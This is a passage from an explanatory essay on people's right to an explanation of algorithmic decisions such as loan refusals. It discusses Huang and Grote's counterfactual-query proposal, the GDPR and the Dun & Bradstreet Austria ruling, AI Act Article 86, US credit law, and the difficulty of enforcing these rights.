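The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need it for informed self-advocacy, which includes contesting decisions. Huang and Grote discuss one of her examples, Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skill service jobs with employers whose software used a personality test. According to a discrimination lawsuit, the test was irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions, including Behm, who had bipolar disorder.

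The most useful counterfactual for Behm would be that a better test result would have got him an interview. If that were false, he could hardly blame the test, and even if it were true, he would still have to show that his condition had lowered his result but didn't affect his work. He had reports from previous jobs that could help him show this. Another applicant with the same result and explanation might have no such reports, so whether an explanation is enough to contest a decision can depend on what other evidence the person has.

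Critics doubt that such explanations are worth the burden they impose. According to Huang and Grote, Taylor argued in 2024 that explanations of algorithms may miss the context of a decision or fail to identify what made the difference. Taylor is also among those who object that a right to explanation would require much more openness than people now expect of businesses and public bodies. Taylor would prefer to assess a system's effects on society. Grote and Paulo add that lay people often lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret an explanation. They suggest that independent institutions should check AI systems for safety, as they do with medicines.

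The evidence in earlier sections supports some of these doubts. Feature attributions can mislead, language models leave out reasons, and an explanation can make people less inclined to appeal without helping them tell whether they have a case. But an independent check of the whole system wouldn't find the missed payment in our applicant's file. Huang and Grote similarly object that the critics' alternatives give the individual no way to act on her own behalf.

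Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, but Huang and Grote find them much less useful for contesting a decision than for recourse. An applicant seeking recourse wants to know about things she can change, such as the size of the loan, but to contest the decision she may need to know about things she can't change, such as her race or sex. A lender that sends her one counterfactual can't serve both purposes, and it has an incentive to choose one that is harmless to itself.

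Ruling out discrimination can take many counterfactuals, because someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as single changes. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white, and still reject her if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Three characteristics with two values each give 7 possible changes, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote therefore propose two additions. The affected person would choose several queries to run on the model, instead of receiving whichever counterfactual the operator picked. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help her choose them, an idea Huang and Grote take from Vredenburgh. Our applicant could run one query on her record without the missed payment and another on her record with a different sex, if the lender's model used sex as an input.

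Huang and Grote's proposal has drawbacks too. Someone who can query a model enough times may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information from its answers, so the operator would have to limit the number of queries. Applicants could learn how to manipulate their details, and better-off people would probably find that easier. Employing case workers would also cost money. Huang and Grote don't claim to know how much of the scheme society should pay for, and they present it as one option among several.

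The argument is most convincing where lay people need help to recognise relevant evidence. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and a vegan diet can provide too little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual could lead a knowledgeable case worker to this overlooked fact, which undermines the prediction more than any other, though the counterfactual doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

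### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some of this evidence. Under Article 15, our applicant can obtain a copy of the personal data the lender processes about her. If a machine alone made a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, she can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions. If the lender relies on a contract or her consent to make one, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

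The leading case on the explanation itself is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". She could not have worked out from this information why she had failed the assessment, and the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was factually wrong.

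That court appointed an expert to determine what she would need. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that the system gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data would have received the same value.

To let her check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores from the same calculation for the six months before and after hers. She could then have seen whether the rule the company described fitted other people's results.

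The Court of Justice of the European Union answered more generally that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A letter stating that the lender would have approved a loan of 10.9 provides this kind of counterfactual, so it could form part of a lawful explanation.

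The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring that an explanation be faithful. A plausible explanation of the refusal would not be enough if the system had worked differently. It therefore seems risky for a lender to comply by using a justification that a language model writes after its decision, unless the lender has tested whether the stated reasons affected the result.

The ruling also limits the use of trade secrecy to refuse access. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret, and the Court found that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. An operator that wants to withhold secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Our applicant might never see the lender's formula, but the lender couldn't refuse to give her any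 information just because the formula is secret.

Article 22's main weakness for the loan applicant is that it covers only decisions made by a machine alone. If a loan officer really considered her case and made the final decision, Article 22 might not apply, though she could still get a copy of her data. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court read "decision" broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, so a lender can't necessarily avoid the rules by having another company calculate the score.

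### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an affected person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

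Article 86 doesn't give the person affected a copy of her data, a human review or a right to have the decision changed. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that the GDPR may therefore limit its practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, maintains that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That aim is reasonable, but the phrase "main elements" allows a much less detailed explanation.

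It is hard to tell whether the right applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original start date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns operators not to assume that every deadline has moved.

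Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system will legally count as high-risk until December 2027, and cite *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, which gives that date for the rules on high-risk systems in general. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the article. The applicant's argument fits the text somewhat better, but she would be safer relying on the GDPR as well.

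### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the required score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued circulars explaining that lenders using complex algorithms must also give specific reasons for denying credit, and that they could not rely on vague reasons from a standard form. It withdrew the circulars in May 2025. Lenders lost the bureau's clearest guidance on AI, but the withdrawal didn't change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons even when their model is opaque.

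The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons they give for a denial in several ways. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. As with the choice of baseline in SHAP, the choice of average can change which reason comes first, and the applicant may not know which average the lender used.

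The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps people correct errors in their credit reports, such as a missed payment that was someone else's. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report has to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. The lender doesn't have to reconsider its refusal after a correction, so the applicant may have to apply again.

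### What the different laws provide

The table includes several other laws for comparison. It simplifies their conditions and exceptions.

| Law | Her recorded data | Reasons or logic | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Copy of her personal data | Procedure and principles actually applied, if a machine alone decided | Yes, for most decisions by machine alone |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not under this article | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Not under this article |
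| US credit law | Credit report behind the refusal | Specific principal reasons | No general right |
| UK data protection law | Copy of her personal data | Information about the decision and its logic | Yes, for significant decisions by machine alone |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Chance to correct wrong data | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | Yes, on appeal, where technically feasible |
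| California's privacy regulations | Access under general privacy law | Logic and result | Sometimes, as an alternative to letting people opt out |
| Australia's privacy law | Access under general privacy law | General description in a privacy policy | No general right |

Some of these rules are recent or still changing. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions but kept the right to contest them. Colorado postponed its law after passing it, so residents need to check which version is in force. Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions from January 2027, but the rules exempt much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law. Australia's new requirement starts on 10 December 2026 and concerns general descriptions, so applicants won't learn from it why a particular lender refused them.

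None of these laws expressly entitles our applicant to a rerun with corrected data, the system's accuracy for people like her, or the results from other models. The European ruling comes closest to requiring a rerun, because a lender has to run its model on altered data, or do an equivalent calculation, to tell her how the result would have changed. But the lender can choose which change to report. The AI Act requires developers to report some results for particular groups, but to the operator, not the people affected.

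Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly. They think a right to explanation covers any evidence that helps a person understand how the operator reached its decision, which may include what-if access. They argue that it should also cover how uncertain the decision was, which disagreement between models can show. They cite a passage in the GDPR's introduction under which operators should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The right to express a point of view could also let a person submit overlooked facts. This is a plausible reading of the law's purpose, but the Court's ruling doesn't go that far, and an introductory passage doesn't create a right by itself.

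They acknowledge three likely objections: training comparison models costs money, since each has to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability; access to the model may reveal business secrets; and somebody has to read what applicants send in. These objections are much stronger against some requests than others. A lender that already has its model running can rerun one corrected application at almost no cost, and the single result reveals little about the model. It would be much harder to demand that a small lender train 100 comparison models for each version in service.

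### Enforcing the rights

A person with a right to evidence may wait years to receive it. The Austrian customer complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The company challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. That decision became final, but the City Council of Vienna refused to enforce it because it considered the information the company had already given sufficient. The customer went back to court, and in February 2025, more than five years after the decision, the Court of Justice answered questions about what the company had to tell her.

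Few people would spend more than five years disputing a phone contract worth €10 a month. Regulators can act on behalf of many people at once, and large fines give companies a reason to comply. But a fine doesn't correct anybody's file, so our applicant would still have to ask the lender for her data, point out the missed payment that isn't hers and request a new decision.
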